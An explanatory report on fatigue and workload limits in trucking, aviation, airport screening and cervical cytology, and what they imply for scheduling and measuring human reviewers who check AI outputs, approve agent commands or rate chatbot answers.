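Drivers used to record their hours in paper logs, which were easy to falsify. From 18 December 2017 nearly all of them had to use an electronic logging device. According to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, the government expected this to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

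Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested that expectation in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years before the mandate, so it changed little for them. The researchers used eight of these carriers as a comparison group for the smaller firms. Their data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018.

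Compliance improved a great deal. Before the mandate, 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators found an intentional hours violation, such as a false log. That fell to 8.0% in the first months and to 6.0% once strict enforcement began in April 2018, according to Scott and colleagues' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* in MHL News. But crashes did not fall. Owner-operators had 11.6% more crashes a week than in the same months of 2017, while large carriers had slightly fewer. After allowing for freight volume and the number of carriers, they concluded that small firms' crashes had not fallen relative to large firms' and might have risen.

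The researchers attribute the result to drivers hurrying. Most drivers earn more when they cover more miles, so an enforced limit on hours cuts their income unless they go faster. The University of Arkansas reports that single-truck carriers had 26% more violations for speeding, following too closely and other unsafe driving after the mandate.

A driver can obey an 11-hour limit and be no safer if she speeds up to cover the same distance. Suppose she used to drive 660 miles in 12 hours, at 55 miles an hour. Her risk of a crash was one unit in each of the first 11 hours and two units in the twelfth, when she was tired, for a total of 13 units a day. Stopping after 11 hours would cut the total to 11 if she kept to the same speed. But to cover 660 miles in that time, she has to average 60 miles an hour. If that raises her risk by a fifth in every hour, her daily total is 13.2, slightly more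 than before.

Sources disagree about whether drivers sped up. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, Steve Bryan, head of the data firm Vigillo, says speeding violations fell dramatically across the industry between the eight months before April 2018 and the eight months after. But this compares August to March with April to November, and the earlier period already includes three months of the mandate. It also pools small carriers with large ones. The study by Scott and colleagues is a better guide because it had a comparison group, although violations are only a rough measure of how fast people drive.

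Any benefit from less fatigue would also have been hard to detect in the crash figures, because the 26 deaths that the government hoped to prevent are less than 1% of the roughly 4,000 a year in US crashes involving large trucks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Large trucks* reports that drivers who admit breaking the hours rules are more likely to say they have recently fallen asleep at the wheel, but that the share of truck crashes to which fatigue contributes is uncertain. The logging study is therefore weak evidence that long hours are harmless. It is better evidence that a regulator can't infer safety from compliance, as one official report did. According to FreightWaves' *'Confounding factors' hindering safety analysis of ELD mandate*, that report treated a fall in hours violations, from 1.19% of inspections in December 2017 to about 0.77% four years later, as a reduction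 in the risk of fatigue-related crashes.

Looser rules have not produced a clear effect either. The agency changed several limits in 2020, and *Data Shows Little Effect from 2020 Hours of Service Changes* (Cullen, 2023) reports that an official review found no significant effect on crash or fatality rates, though the logging mandate complicated the comparison. *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026) describes the agency's plan to test more flexible hours in 2027 with 512 drivers for four months each. Half will be able to pause the 14-hour clock for up to three hours a day. The rest will be able to split their ten hours off so that the longest period in the sleeper berth can be as short as five hours, instead of the current minimum of seven. The trial will cover about 170 years of driving, which is too little to compare crash rates, so the agency will have to rely on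 other measures.

Code reviewers who earn a bonus for each pull request would have the same reason to hurry if their employer shortened their workday, and their logged hours would still comply with the limit.

### Pilots who must declare themselves fit

The US rule for airline pilots, Part 117 of the federal aviation regulations, combines limits on hours with the pilot's own judgement. It took effect in January 2014 and was the first major revision of the limits in 60 years, according to the Air Line Pilots Association's *Guide to Part 117 Flight-Time Limitations and Rest Requirements* (2015). The rule applies to passenger flights, but cargo airlines may follow older limits.

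With a crew of two, pilots may fly for up to eight or nine hours in a duty period limited to between nine and 14 hours, depending on when it starts and how many flights it includes. The limits are shortest for duty that begins in the middle of the night, so the rule accounts for the body clock, unlike the trucking limits. Pilots must also have ten hours of rest beforehand, with the opportunity for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep.

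Pilots must also declare when they are unfit to fly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Fitness for duty* (2024) requires them to report for duty rested and prepared. If a pilot reports that she is too fatigued to fly safely, the airline may not assign her the duty and she may not accept it. Pilots must state before each flight that they are fit, and the airline must relieve any pilot who later reports being too fatigued to continue.

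Under Part 117, a pilot who feels unfit can stop before reaching the limit on her hours, but she can't exceed it because she feels well. Overconfidence therefore does less harm than it would if pilots set their own hours, since the limit still applies to those who misjudge their fitness.

A declaration can also include facts that a duty log doesn't. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, covers fatigue from commuting in its guidance on the fitness rule. A pilot whose duty starts at nine may have got up at three to travel to the airport, and she may be the only person who knows it. Similarly, an engineer may be the only person who knows that she was up all night with a baby before she started reviewing code.

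The weak point is the pilot's judgement of how those facts have affected her. At the start of a duty, she has to predict how alert she will be ten hours later. After one sleepless night she will probably feel bad enough to speak up, but after a week of short nights she may declare herself fit in good faith when she is not. After several hundred flights, she may also declare herself fit out of habit, just as programmers approve routine prompts.

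There is little public data on how often US pilots decline to fly because of fatigue, and a count would be hard to interpret. Suppose pilots turned down three duties in every 1,000. That could mean only three pilots were unfit, or that 50 were unfit and 47 flew anyway. Some of those 47 may not have noticed their fatigue, while others may have noticed it but feared for their pay or standing with the airline.

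Part 117 also lets airlines exceed its limits if they run an FAA-approved fatigue risk management system. The airline must show that the system protects against fatigue at least as well as the standard limits do. The system must include a fatigue policy, training, fatigue reporting by crews, fatigue monitoring, a process for reporting incidents and an evaluation of the results. An airline that wants to fly a longer route might have its pilots wear wrist monitors to record their sleep, and have them take the psychomotor vigilance task during the flight. It would then compare the results with those from a route within the limits.

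This is the only arrangement described here that measures fatigue itself, and it is also the most expensive. Its standard of proof is modest, because an alternative only has to be no worse than the ordinary limits, which are assumed to be safe enough. Accident figures can't settle whether those limits are right, because US passenger airlines have too few fatal crashes to reveal a change in the rate.

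### Twenty minutes at the X-ray screen

At European airports, screeners may examine X-ray images of baggage for up to 20 minutes at a time, and must then take a ten-minute break or change to another task. The limit seems to come from laboratory work on vigilance, but in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) could support this origin only with the opinion of an airport security expert.

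Their trial is one of the few in which tired workers could stop when they chose. At one international airport, they randomly assigned screeners either to keep the 20-minute limit or to work for up to an hour, with permission to stop earlier if they felt tired or unable to concentrate. The trial lasted 18 weeks, and the analysis included 22 screeners with long sessions and 19 with short ones. The X-ray system occasionally projected an image of a threat, such as a gun, onto a passenger's bag, and the researchers counted how many of these each screener caught.

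Screeners with long sessions worked for about 35 minutes at a time and caught 85.5% of the planted threats, compared with 85.7% in the other group. With so few people, this comparison alone can't rule out a loss of four or five percentage points. Buser and colleagues therefore tracked detection minute by minute within the long sessions. They found no significant decline at low and average workloads, but at high workloads screeners caught fewer threats as the session went on, decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search.

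An earlier field study they describe, by Meuter and Lacherez, found the same combination. At more than 5.4 images a minute, screeners caught 94% of planted threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so the share they missed more than doubled. Detection did not decline at slower rates.

A much larger study gives slight support to the 20-minute limit. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 642,035 planted threats shown to 1,482 screeners who worked in sessions of about 20 minutes. Detection fell during the session, and faster at high workloads. If these screeners caught about 85% of the threats, as screeners did in the smaller trial, the decline was about one percentage point over 20 minutes. Working in a quiet room away from the passengers raised detection by slightly more than that.

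In the smaller trial, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, workload, time of day and date combined. An airport might therefore gain more by moving its weakest screeners to other work, or training them better, than by any change to the 20-minute limit.

The screeners' decisions about when to stop are harder to interpret. In a survey afterwards, 15 of them said that, on average, screening became difficult after 39 minutes and 32 minutes was about the right session length. At ordinary workloads, they felt the strain before any clear loss of detection, so stopping when they felt it would have been soon enough. Their detection fell under high workload, yet they did not stop earlier in those sessions. If anything, the sessions they ended by choice were longer (p = 0.059).

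That evidence comes from only 129 sessions, about one in nine of those in the long-session group. Most of the others ended for outside reasons or lasted their full length. The freedom to stop may also have kept average performance up, because a screener who felt bad at 25 minutes could leave before she started missing things. If so, an airport that required everyone to work the full hour would get worse results than the trial suggests.

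Laboratory studies also give little reason to require fixed breaks. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger had professional screeners do an hour of simulated screening, either without a break or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Neither group's performance declined, but the group with breaks reported less distress. In another experiment, by Chavaillaz and colleagues, novices who could take breaks whenever they wanted did as well as those on fixed schedules.

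Buser and colleagues suggest considering screening periods of 30 or 40 minutes, which would probably do little harm where images arrive slowly. The harm seems to depend on pace as well as duration, so a time limit is a crude safeguard. The result applies best to chatbot raters who work against a timer, because the screeners had only 20 seconds to decide on each bag.

### A hundred slides a day

Cytotechnologists are laboratory workers who check smear tests by searching slides of cervical cells for signs of cancer. Most slides contain none, and a missed abnormality may go undiscovered for years. In 1988, after newspapers reported that overworked laboratory staff were missing cancers, Congress passed a law under which regulators later capped the number of slides each cytotechnologist could examine.

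Under the regulations, no one may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours. The limit covers a person's total across all laboratories, so someone who reads 100 slides in one can't read 50 more in another that evening. Counting across workplaces would matter for chatbot raters too, since they can work for several companies on the same day. The regulations treat 100 as an absolute maximum and forbid laboratories from using it as a target. Each laboratory must set a personal limit for every cytotechnologist, based on ability, and reassess it at least every six months.

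Someone who reads slides for only part of the day gets a proportionate limit, so four hours of reading permits 50 slides. A formula in state revisions proposed by New York's Wadsworth Center (2026) counts only the hours spent examining slides, not breaks or other duties. Without that condition, a laboratory could give someone four hours of paperwork and still have her read a full day's slides in the other four.

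The law also requires a qualified colleague to re-examine at least 10% of the cases that a cytotechnologist has called negative, including some from patients at higher risk, before results go out. Suppose a cytotechnologist reads 2,000 slides in a month, of which 100 are abnormal, and misses 20 of the abnormal ones. A random tenth of her negative slides will contain about two of those 20. The re-examination corrects few of her errors, but it gives the laboratory an estimate of her error rate that doesn't depend on her own opinion of her work.

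Imaging systems complicated the counting of slides. From 2003, laboratories could use a system that scans each slide and picks out the fields most likely to contain abnormal cells. Faison (2012) describes one that presents 22 fields. If the cytotechnologist sees nothing wrong in them, she can call the slide negative without looking at the rest. Otherwise, she has to examine the whole slide.

The upper limit for this system was once 200 slides a day, and laboratories counted slides inconsistently. In 2010 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clarified the count. Gutierrez (2016), in *Cytology Workload Issues*, an FDA presentation, gives the weights and the minutes they stand for in an eight-hour day:

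| What she examines | Counts as | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fields that the machine selected | 0.5 slide | 2.4 |
| The whole slide, without selected fields | 1 slide | 4.8 |
| The selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 |

Suppose 100 slides need only the selected fields, 30 need both steps, and five need a full examination because the machine failed to select any fields. She has then used 50 + 45 + 5 = 100 units on 135 slides and filled 480 minutes, without allowing for a break.

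This is the closest legal precedent for limits on reviewing AI outputs. A machine goes over the material first, and a person decides whether to accept the result, often after seeing only what the machine selected. Faults are rare, and a missed one may stay hidden for years. Regulators recognised that a machine's help makes each item quicker to review, but that each item still adds to the reviewer's workload. A company could count pull requests the same way, as half a unit when the engineer reads only the lines an AI tool has marked, and as one and a half when she reads those lines first and then everything else.

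The precedent supports the method of counting more strongly than the limit of 100. Gutierrez notes that this limit rests on expert consensus. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention timed 102 cytotechnologists, the median time for a full examination implied a limit close to 100, but a quarter of readings took long enough to imply a lower one. A recommendation in CAP Today, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists, says laboratories using these machines should average no more than 70 units a day, which would allow nearly seven minutes for a full slide instead of 4.8. The timings show how fast people work, but a safe limit also depends on how much they miss at that speed.

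The weights could also discourage cytotechnologists from acting on their doubts. A slide that a cytotechnologist passes after viewing only the selected fields uses half a unit of her allowance, while one she has doubts about uses one and a half units. This difference fairly reflects the time each slide takes. But if her employer praises or pays her for the number of slides she finishes, each doubt lowers her total, and she may come to want stronger evidence before she looks further.

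Gutierrez also outlines a proposal to give each person her own weights, which the imaging system would update from her previous two to four weeks of work. This would suit people who are naturally fast or slow. But if someone hurried because she was exhausted, her shorter times would lower her weights and raise the number of slides she may read. Limiting how far the weights can move, which the proposal mentions as a possibility, would reduce this effect, as would checking that her accuracy had not fallen.

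Smear test slides also vary less in the work they take than most AI outputs do. A pull request, for example, may change five lines or 800, so a company that capped pull requests regardless of size would push its engineers towards the short ones. A workload cap also won't help reviewers catch a fault outside what the machine selected, because even a rested reviewer wouldn't see it.

### The same engineer under each rule

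The three kinds of limit would treat the engineer who reviews code and approves an agent's commands quite differently:

| Her situation | Hour limit | Item cap | Declaration of fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:30 a.m., after a week of five-hour nights | She carries on | She carries on | She probably declares herself fit |
| 4 a.m., on duty since the previous morning | She has to stop | She carries on if there were few commands | She may well ask for relief |
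| 11 a.m., after 300 quick approvals | She carries on | She has to stop | She may not feel tired |
| 7 p.m., after ten hours on one difficult change | She has to stop | She carries on, with one item counted | She may notice, but want to finish |

A company could use all three and make her stop whenever any one applied, as airlines do with two. This would catch more of the dangerous hours but also send home more people who were still working well. It would probably miss the week of short nights, because she has worked normal hours, read a normal number of items and feels much as she did the day before. To stop her then, the company would need to measure her sleep, alertness or errors.

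## Scheduling review work

A company that limits its reviewers' hours still has to decide how many outputs to send them. A larger load gives a reviewer the chance to catch more faults, but if it also makes her worse at spotting them, she may catch fewer in total.

### When more review catches fewer faults

Suppose an AI system produces 400 outputs a day and software ranks them by risk. The riskiest 100 contain 60% of the faults, the riskiest 150 contain 72% and the riskiest 200 contain 80%. A reviewer who reads 100 outputs catches 90% of the faults in them, and that share falls by 0.2 percentage points for each additional output.

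| Outputs she reads | Share of all faults they contain | Share of those she catches | Share of all faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| 150 | 72% | 80% | 57.6% |
| 200 | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| 400 | 100% | 30% | 30% |

Of these four loads, she catches the most faults with 150 outputs. With 200, she sees another 8% of the faults and catches 70% of those, a gain of 5.6 points. But her catch rate on the first 150 outputs also falls from 80% to 70%, a loss of 7.2 points. If she has to read all 400, she catches about half as many faults as she would with 150.

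Two reviewers who read 200 outputs each catch 70% of the faults, and four who read 100 each catch 90%. Two reviewers would do slightly better if they skipped the 100 least risky outputs and read 150 each. If the risk ranking is sound throughout, the 300 riskiest outputs contain at least 90% of the faults, and the two reviewers would catch 80% of those, or at least 72% of the total.

All these results depend on the assumed rate of decline. If the reviewer lost 0.1 points per output, 200 would be the best of the four loads, and she would catch 64% of the faults. If she lost 0.05, reading all 400 would be best, and she would catch 75%.

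Field studies have found smaller declines than the 0.2 points in the example. Busy airport screeners caught 94% of planted threats at first and 87% after 30 minutes, a drop of about 0.04 points per image. In English breast screening, the best estimate was an 8% fall in the odds of detection over 200 cases, which would lower a reviewer's detection rate from 90% to about 89%.

Tiredness alone is therefore unlikely to explain the numbers in the table, but time pressure might. In an eight-hour day, the reviewer has almost five minutes per output when reviewing 100 outputs, but only 72 seconds when reviewing 400. Time pressure may also explain why doctors on shorter shifts made more errors, since they had to fit the same work into fewer hours.

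How a company should schedule reviews depends on why a reviewer misses faults. If she works at a steady pace but gets tired, she should start with the riskiest outputs, because adding more at the end of the day doesn't reduce the number of faults she finds earlier. If she rushes from the start to finish the queue, reordering it won't help, and the company has to shorten it. The company should also have someone check a random sample of the skipped outputs, because the software that ranks outputs by risk may miss the same faults as the model that produced them.

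### Software that divides the cases

Ranking cases by risk doesn't account for who is available to review them. In methods called learning to defer, software decides whether a model or a person should give the verdict on each case. Many earlier versions sent each case to whoever was most likely to be right, so an analyst who was better than everyone else at everything would have received the whole queue. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called DeCCaF that limits how many cases each person gets in a batch, such as a day's work.

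DeCCaF starts with a classifier that estimates how likely each case is to be fraudulent, and so how likely its own verdict is to be right. Another model uses past verdicts to estimate each analyst's chance of judging the case correctly. It needs only one analyst's verdict on each past case. A solver then searches for the assignments that maximize the expected number of correct verdicts, given everyone's capacity. The training gives more weight to cases where an error would cost more.

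The solver has to consider the whole batch. Suppose Dana and Eli can each take one more case. Dana has a 95% chance of judging the first correctly and a 90% chance of judging the second correctly, while Eli's chances are 94% and 60%. If Dana gets the first case because she is slightly better at it, Eli gets the second, and they can expect 1.55 correct verdicts. Swapping the cases raises that to 1.84.

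Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of a million synthetic bank-account applications modelled on real ones, with a fraud rate of 1.1%. A separate model flagged suspicious applications, and the classifier and nine simulated analysts each judged about a tenth of those. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. Compared with random assignment, the reduction ranged from about 1% to 19% across six combinations of alert rate and error cost. But the simulated analysts were as reliable on their last case as on their first, so although DeCCaF can keep to a workload limit, it can't help a manager choose one.

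Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, add fatigue to the problem. Their method, FALCON, counts how many cases a person has judged in a session. It uses that count and the current image to decide whether she or the model should judge the next case. In their simulation, a person's accuracy rises briefly as she warms up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

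accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

n is the number of cases the reviewer has judged, m is the midpoint of the decline and k sets its steepness. With a peak accuracy of 95%, a floor of 65%, m = 40 and k = 0.1, she is right 91% of the time after 20 cases, 80% after 40 and 69% after 60.

FALCON learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions. It gets a reward for every correct verdict, whether from the person or the model, and a penalty if the share of cases it sends to the person leaves a set range, such as 55% to 65%. Each case the person judges after the warm-up makes their next verdicts less reliable, so FALCON gets more reward by saving the person for cases the model would probably get wrong.

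Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, including everyday objects and colon tissue, in sessions of 100 or 200 images. Its accuracy, averaged over the possible splits of work between person and model, was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. On the everyday objects, the lead grew to four or five points when the simulated person tired quickly. When the simulated person hardly tired, dividing the images was no better than giving them all to the person or all to the model.

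The benefit therefore depends on the fatigue curves, which Zhang and colleagues drew at random from preset ranges rather than fitting them to real reviewers. For one check they used a published curve from mammogram reading, in which radiologists' correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again beat its competitors, but the reviewer was still simulated and the images showed colon tissue, not mammograms. The method would have gained much less with the English screening readers, whose detection hardly changed over 200 cases.

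The simulated person is also as accurate on hard images as on easy ones, which makes her unusually useful on images that are hard for the model. A real reviewer often finds the same images difficult. FALCON also resets its count for each session, so it would treat the engineer after a week of five-hour nights the same as a rested colleague.

When FALCON withholds a case from a tired person, the model decides it alone. If FALCON did this with an agent's commands at four in the morning, nobody would check them. Waking a colleague or holding the commands until morning would be safer.

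Outside a simulation, it is also hard to find out which verdicts were correct. *PixSim* (2026), a paper on a simulator of instant-payment fraud, notes that once a payment is blocked, no one learns whether it was fraudulent. An engineer who refuses a command may likewise never learn whether it would have done damage.

### Breaks and session length

FALCON assumes that people recover overnight and not during a session, so it can't show when they should take a break. The evidence for frequent compulsory breaks is weak. Breaks did not improve airport screeners' detection in simulated work or noticeably change the Swedish nurses' ratings. Mammogram readers worked for two hours without a clear loss of detection.

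Breaks may be more useful when the work is fast. If the busy airport screeners' detection rate fell steadily between measurements and a break fully restored it, taking one after 20 minutes instead of 30 would raise their average from about 92% to 93% and prevent about one miss in seven.

But ten minutes off in every 30 removes a third of the reviewing time. Unless the employer adds 50% more reviewers, the existing ones have to work 50% faster to get through the same work, which could cancel the benefit.

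A break may also make reviewers more likely to object without making them better at finding faults. Evidence from one breast-screening centre suggests this, since readers there called back a higher proportion of patients for further tests just after breaks. For an engineer who approves commands, a few needless refusals after lunch would be a minor problem if the extra caution also prevented a deletion.

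The case for fixed breaks is strongest for chatbot raters who work on a short timer, particularly since airport screeners who were free to stop did not stop earlier when they were busy. Code reviewers can probably choose when to take breaks, as long as there is time for breaks between reviews in the queue.

### Night work and recovery

Night work seems to matter more than the exact length of a session. The radiology fellows' rate of important errors was about ten per 1,000 scans higher at night than by day, although they had less work then.

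A company can reduce night work by postponing reviews that can wait until morning. If an agent proposes 100 repair commands overnight and 80 can wait until nine, the night engineer has to judge only 20 near the low point of her body clock. The morning team needs enough time to review the other 80. For commands that can't wait, the company could schedule a rested reviewer to start late in the evening, so that nobody approves them after a full day's work.

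Total weekly hours matter too. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* (Kayser, Puig and Estepp, 2022) reports that the Boston interns had twice as many lapses of attention on the traditional schedule as on the shorter one. Few reviewers work either schedule, so the result supports not adding nights on call to a full week more than it supports cutting an ordinary week.

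How long recovery takes depends on how the person lost sleep. Kayser and colleagues report that one night of sleep can restore performance after a night awake, but that people need several nights to recover from repeated short nights. An engineer who has worked through a single night may therefore be fit again after a day off and a full night's sleep, but one day off is probably not enough after a week of five-hour nights.

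A rota could fix a reviewer's time off in advance. Letting her return when she feels ready would be unwise, since people in the 60-hour experiment overestimated how far their reaction times had recovered. Single nights on call, each followed by a free day, would also be easier to recover from than a week of broken sleep.

### Rotation and routine prompts

Longer rest won't do much for an engineer who has stopped reading familiar prompts. To prevent this, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends moving people between tasks. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) doesn't specify how often they should move or how much it helps. In laboratory studies of vigilance, people perform better when the task is more varied. This gives rotation some support, but the studies don't show how large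 the effect would be for reviewers who rotate between kinds of AI output.

Rotating between tasks too often could also do harm. Kayser and colleagues describe an experiment in which people switched rapidly and unpredictably between two tasks. Sleep-deprived participants made more errors than rested ones and lost more time at each switch. An hour of approving commands followed by an hour of reading code involves only one switch, so it should be safer than a queue that mixes the two, especially at night. If both tasks are demanding, the change may relieve boredom without giving the engineer any rest.

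Showing a reviewer fewer routine prompts is a more direct remedy for habituation. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands in a week, ten of them dangerous, and the reviewer is so used to approving that she refuses only two of the ten. A filter could approve the 900 most routine commands automatically. If it wrongly approves one dangerous command, she sees 100 commands, nine of them dangerous. Fewer dangerous commands will then run than before if she catches more than two of the nine (22%). She probably will, because nearly one prompt in ten is now dangerous and she has far fewer to read.

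The filter would do more harm than good if it approved the worst command of the week, so a company should use it for commands whose effects are easy to reverse and keep asking a person to review commands that involve deletions or passwords.

The same measure can have quite different effects on tired people and on people who have grown used to the prompts:

| Measure | Effect on fatigue | Effect on habituation |
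|---|---|---|
| Short breaks | May help in long or fast sessions | Probably brief |
| Several full nights of sleep | Helps after repeated short nights | Little |
| Moving work from night to day | Probably helps | None expected |
| Rotation between tasks | Helps if the new task is lighter | May help, but the size is unknown |
| Fewer routine prompts | Helps if the total work falls | Probably helps |

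If the engineer's refusals return to their usual level by the next morning, the company should look first at her hours. If they stay low after a good night's sleep, it should change what she reviews.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including some that grade students and some that help read medical scans. This requirement would not normally cover ordinary code review for a mail program.

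*Article 14* (European Commission) requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. *Article 26* (European Commission) also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

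These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and employment. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

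Article 14 doesn't mention working hours, workload or fatigue. The "necessary support" in Article 26 could include enough time for each case, but the article doesn't specify this. A regulator might argue that a radiologist in the eleventh hour of a shift cannot properly monitor a system, but the hospital would not have broken any limit on working hours in Article 14.

Official guidance had not filled this gap by May 2026. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines that month covered only which systems count as high-risk, and that guidance on compliance would follow. The amended Act provides for guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, so the Commission could still address workload in those guidelines.

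The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight, and "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. It doesn't specify the maximum workload or the length of the cool-down periods. EU institutions can use the checklist to assess their own arrangements, but it is not a formal test of legal compliance.

Limits on workload also have little effect if reviewers can't act on what they find. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* describes how Polish employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to decide how much help jobseekers received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Smaller caseloads would have given advisers more time to find mistakes, but those whose managers opposed overrides would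 still have had trouble correcting them.

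## Measuring reviewers' reliability from outside

Limits on hours and items don't account for problems such as the engineer's week of short nights. To notice those, her employer has to examine her work or her alertness. The employer can measure her errors by planting faults in the items she reviews or having someone else review the same items, but this is slow. Activity logs and alertness tests give results the same day, but those results are only loosely related to errors.

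### Planted faults at the airport

A planted test item has a known correct verdict and is mixed in with the real ones. Airport screeners, for example, see projected threats on 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener raises the alarm, the system tells her at once whether the threat was a projection. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who catch too few projected threats to retrain and pass a test before they screen again.

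Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, to find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. Their measure was reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. On average, 125 images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. A reliability of 0.8 took 214 images and 0.9 took 481. Screeners saw about 345 images in half a year.

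The test became worse at distinguishing between screeners as their average score rose. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 images in the first half-year and 189 in the last, because most screeners now scored near the top and luck explained more of the remaining differences. The screeners may have become better at finding weapons or come to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

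Screeners' scores on planted images predict how well they find real prohibited items. In 1,184 covert tests, people carried prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags, and screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item, which would raise an average screener's detection rate from 79% to about 85%. But these are differences between people over many months, and the study didn't test whether the scores reflect a decline in one person's performance during a shift.

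Planted threats were easier to find than real ones, and some look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and found visible artifacts or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse, in 34% of them. The share was 65% when the software had projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it had used a bag. *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) later found that artifacts had only a small effect on detection.

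Code has the same problem. If a company makes its test faults by deleting a line from working code, reviewers may learn to spot missing lines while overlooking the mistakes that agents make, and the score would be too high. The score could also be too low if the planted faults are of a kind that reviewers rarely see in the real queue, because people are worse at detecting rare targets. Planting more faults may improve detection by making them less rare, but then the score overstates what reviewers would catch without the programme.

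Immediate feedback can also mislead reviewers. When the airport system reports that a suspicious bag contains no projected image, the screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A company that plants faults in code should reveal them only after the reviewer's final verdict. Before merging the code, it must remove any planted faults the reviewer approved.

### How many planted faults it takes

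Suppose the engineer catches 80% of faults when rested, and her employer suspects that she catches only 65% after a night on call. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large, with a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. In each condition it needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.80 − 0.65)² ≈ 135

planted faults, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. If her detection fell only to 75%, it would need about 1,090 in each condition.

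With one planted fault per shift, a single engineer would need 270 shifts, which is more than a working year. Twenty engineers would each need only seven rested shifts and seven tired ones. At 15 minutes per item, reviewing the 270 faults would take 67.5 hours, in addition to the time needed to write them. The company should also assign the faults to rested and tired shifts at random, so that the harder ones don't all fall on night shifts.

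Planted faults from a single shift give only a rough estimate of one reviewer's reliability. If she catches eight of ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. A reviewer whose true rate is 65% will catch at least eight of ten about a quarter of the time. Ten planted faults would already make up almost a third of the work of someone who handles 32 pull requests a day. Planted faults are therefore much better for comparing schedules or teams than for deciding whether a particular reviewer should stop for the day.

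Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test item could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. This would hardly work with ordinary faults, because an engineer who catches 80% of them would miss at least one of ten on 89% of her rested shifts and so be on a break nearly every day. Blatant faults would work better. If she catches 99% of those when rested and 90% when tired, she will miss at least one of ten on about 10% of rested shifts and 65% of tired ones. That might be a usable alarm for drifting attention, but she could catch every blatant fault and still miss subtle ones.

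A score on planted faults also leaves out false alarms, so on its own it can't distinguish poorer detection from greater reluctance to object. Neither Buser and colleagues nor Latscha and colleagues could measure how often screeners stopped harmless bags. A company can measure false alarms by including items it knows to be sound.

### Raters and questions with no right answer

Planted items are harder to make when reviewers rate chatbot answers, because two sensible people can prefer different answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists two usual ways to validate such ratings: agreement among raters, and agreement with "gold" labels that the designers chose. According to *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), gold labels can reveal a worker's expertise and attentiveness, but cost and data privacy often rule them out.

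Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that test questions need near-certain answers and the same format as the real questions. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred. To find candidates, they run a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and keep the pairs with the highest-confidence predictions. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's prediction matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence.

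Researchers tested 90 raters with either realistic test questions, made from the pairs with the most certain answers, or obvious ones, such as an instruction to select the first option. Raters who got all the test questions right also did better on the ordinary questions, and the gap was larger with the realistic test questions. This makes sense, because someone who is skimming can still notice an instruction. But the pairs with the most certain answers are also likely to be the easiest, so they should expose a rater who clicks at random but may miss one who is too tired to weigh two close answers.

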